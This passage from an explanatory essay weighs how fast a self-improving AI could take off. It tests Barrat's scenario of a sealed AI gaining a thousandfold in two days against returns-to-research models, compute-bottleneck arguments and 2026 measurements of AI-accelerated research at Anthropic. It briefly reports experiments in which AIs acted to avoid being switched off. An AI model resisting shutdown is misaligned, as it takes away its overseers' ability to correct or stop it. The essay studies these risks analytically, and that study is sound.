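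He has kept the first assumption, that gains do not shrink. In the same interview he defended it by saying that intelligence has no practical limit. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than dogs and people more intelligent than chimpanzees, he argued, and there is no reason to think that the series ends with people. He may well be right, but progress without a limit can still be slow. Suppose the first rewrite adds 3%, the second 1.5%, the third 1%, and the nth 3% divided by n. Intelligence then grows without limit, but a thousandfold increase takes around 10^100 rewrites.

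Barrat has almost completely changed his view of the hardware AI needs. The Busy Child needed only one sealed computer. In 2026 he called AI "a hungry beast", pointed to the size of its data centres, and predicted that data centres would soon be building themselves. An AI that needs so much hardware can't become a thousand times more intelligent in two days unless the buildings, chips and power are already there. He also admitted that he had been wrong to expect a government body such as the US National Security Agency to create AGI first because of its secret budget, and that he had not foreseen that private companies would lead. He added that AGI "hasn't been created yet".

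Barrat's reasons for despair have changed too. In 2013 he feared that AI's introduction would be "as abrupt as nuclear fission's" and that nobody would be ready. By 2026 he thought that the warnings had come and that people were ignoring them. As evidence he cited experiments in which AIs acted to avoid being switched off, and the alarm of leading researchers. He said that nobody with the power to change course was doing anything about it. He hoped for what the ethicist Wendell Wallach calls a chastening accident, one bad enough to frighten people into acting, but he did not expect AI to cause one that people would survive. Barrat's pessimism no longer depends on a two-day takeoff, because a slow one could end as badly if people ignore warnings for years.

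## Research on takeoff speed, 2014 to 2026

A year after Barrat's first book, Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to the speed of takeoff. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, people would have to rely on precautions they had already taken, while a slow one would give them time to set up new institutions and correct mistakes. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable.

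He expressed the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. Once the AI does most of the work on itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, as the Busy Child's does. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the rise in optimization power, and intelligence goes up by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might be low near human level, since the AI could quickly absorb what people have written or move to more hardware. But he had no measurements of recalcitrance, so he could not calculate a takeoff speed from the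 ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance.

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, defined slow takeoff by its economic effects. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be obvious. Christiano expected a takeoff that was slow in this sense but could still be over in a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

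Christiano mainly argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement should come before one that is excellent at it. This contradicts Good's guess about a "critical size" below which machines would be of little use. People who expect a sudden jump point to human evolution, in which a modest change from an ape's brain led to an enormous change in technology. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting apes for technology, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful. His answer is persuasive about abilities that developers are working towards, but less so about any that appear by accident.

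### The returns model

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) replaced recalcitrance with a quantity that researchers can estimate from past progress. They asked what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software while the amount of computer hardware stayed the same. They use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including training methods and data. If progress keeps accelerating in this scenario, they call it a software intelligence explosion.

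Whether it does depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort, including all past work, doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as much effort as all the work before it.

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the total effort required by 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before. But doubling the software's efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, who do the work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last. The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, would take from two starting speeds.

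| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings if the first takes a month | Ten doublings if the first takes five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 3.3 months | 17 hours |
| 1.2 | 89% | 6.3 months | 31 hours |
| 1 | 100% | 10 months | 50 hours |
| 0.5 | 200% | 85 years | 7 months |

The Busy Child improves by a constant percentage at constant intervals, which corresponds to r = 1. Its thousandfold gain takes two days because its intelligence doubles every five hours, a rate that depends on Barrat's assumption about how many minutes a rewrite takes. If the first doubling took a month, even r = 2 would not produce a thousandfold gain in days.

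Five hours is extremely short compared with the pace of past progress. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that between 2012 and 2017 the computing power needed to run image recognition at a given standard halved about every 15 months. Research would have to go some 2,000 times faster to halve it every five hours. Eth and Davidson think that the first AI able to fully automate AI research might create dramatically more advanced systems "within months".

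A thousandfold gain in efficiency means doing the same work with a thousandth of the computing power, or running a thousand copies instead of one. It is also different from a thousandfold gain in intelligence, just as a thousand competent physicists are different from one physicist of unheard-of ability. Eth and Davidson distinguish improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability, but point out that efficiency gains can often be turned into capability gains. If training becomes cheaper, a developer can train a larger model for the same money, and larger models tend to be more capable.

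To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. If software efficiency doubled every 15 months while effort doubled every 18, r would be 18 ÷ 15 = 1.2. They use the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort and draw on data from several areas of computer science. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

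Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These are informed guesses, and they don't independently confirm the earlier result, since Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates of returns.

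### Harder ideas and scarce compute

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. One of his objections is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

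The returns model already allows for research becoming harder. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled roughly twenty times over the same four decades, which would make r about 5. Research on chips became much harder, but r was still far above the threshold of 1. Thorstad needs to show that difficulty rises fast enough to push r below 1 for AI software, and the chip example does not show this.

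Thorstad also argued that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess. The value of r can't settle this, because it measures efficiency rather than performance. But whether the gains look linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. There is no agreed scale for ability at AI research, which is what matters here.

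The dispute over compute is harder to resolve. Researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments on large models need a lot of hardware. Automation would multiply the researchers but not the hardware. If research effort is the square root of labour times compute, so that the two matter equally, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 41%. Progress then accelerates only if r exceeds 2, instead of 1.

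Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less compute. If every doubling of efficiency lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same hardware, the threshold goes back to 1. This argument applies to ideas that researchers can test on small models, but not to an algorithm whose benefits appear only in the largest ones.

Past data on AI companies does not settle whether limited compute would prevent an intelligence explosion. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), studied four leading developers from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model implied that labour could easily replace compute, but another, which accounted for the growing size of the best models, implied that it could not. Counting only researchers may also lead to overestimates of r, because compute for experiments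 was growing too, and some of the progress attributed to people may have come from hardware.

### Measurements from 2026

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first detailed outside study of how much AI was speeding up research at a leading developer. Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

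METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

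METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so people were still part of the loop that METR measured.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help most in estimating r. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

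The index itself is another source of doubt. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like those of the Celsius scale. "Twice as fast" may therefore mean twice as many points but not twice as much improvement. Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a similar index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the new acceleration is in addition to that one.

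In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Because training compute has not sped up, she reasoned, doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raised the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times.

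On these assumptions, compute seriously limits progress, since a tenfold gain in labour only doubles it. But this limit has not stopped the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this rules out the view, which he attributes to some economists, that extra labour would make little difference without extra compute. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

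Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating, which he says "could go either way". Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two or three times faster, a pace he thinks society could not handle.

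Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of speedup. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 10 November 2026 before its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the general pace of its progress and its expectations of future models, not on the observed abilities of current ones.

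The filing is therefore partly a forecast, and Anthropic did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. The company's August risk report had put the speedup below a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted version that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

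*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark published in October, tested something closer to the compute dispute. It gave AI models eight open-ended research problems. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Models were scored on how much computing they needed to match the best attempt by a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An AI that chooses better experiments can partly make up for a shortage of hardware.

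Since December 2025 this efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But when Jaffe and Sherburn measured the models by their final performance, they found a constant doubling time of 14.6 months. Whether the same experiments show an acceleration therefore depends on the scale, which is an example of Lewis's problem. The benchmark also supplies the research problems, so it doesn't test whether the models can choose good ones.

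In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. He reported that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Yet he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because developers use compute to find better algorithms as well as to train the models they release.

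### Barrat's five assumptions

Barrat's assumption that gains do not shrink has held up fairly well. It amounts to r = 1, which is within the range Davidson and Houlden consider plausible and slightly below their middle value. The 2026 evidence is also encouraging, since METR saw a year of faster progress without strong diminishing returns. But a year of mixed human and AI research is a short test. Nobody knows whether returns would hold up over the ten doublings in his scenario, and they must fall eventually if there is a limit to how efficient software can be.

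No evidence supports the assumption that each round takes minutes. METR measured an acceleration over months, with roughly two years' worth of progress in one year. Nobody has observed a takeoff within days, or an AI making itself generally more capable by 3% every 12 minutes. In TasteVal, a single research problem could run for up to 120 hours, more than twice as long as the Busy Child's whole takeoff. Eth and Davidson note that training a new generation of AI can take months, though they think better algorithms could shorten this. Even Cotra's naive extrapolation spans most of a year.

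Barrat also assumed that the AI needs no new hardware and no slow experiments. Kaplan's figures support the idea that software alone can bring large gains, and METR found an acceleration not caused by faster growth in training compute. Neither finding supports the assumption about experiments, because the laboratories behind these gains had large amounts of compute to experiment with, while the Busy Child had one sealed computer. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period, so it remains unclear how far AI researchers could get on a large but fixed stock of hardware.

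Researchers have largely not tested whether one system would pull far ahead of the others. Anthropic's acceleration of 1.9 is higher than the 1.4 for all developers together, which might indicate a growing lead. METR suggests that earlier scores may instead have understated Anthropic's progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks competitors could learn from its methods, which fits Hanson's view that innovations spread. They also suggest that Anthropic can keep some of its methods secret for a time.

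The last assumption was that human-level AI would arrive with little warning, and events have weakened it. A developer has told investors that it expects AI to double its rate of progress, and outside evaluators have published estimates of the speedup while people still direct the research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so the economic warning that Christiano described has not come.

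Much of the warning depends on what companies choose to reveal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that with public models alone, one could still claim that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but that the unreleased models make this claim untenable. Companies can also miss the signs themselves. On 2 November, Anthropic added to its filing that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration in its own development only after it had happened.
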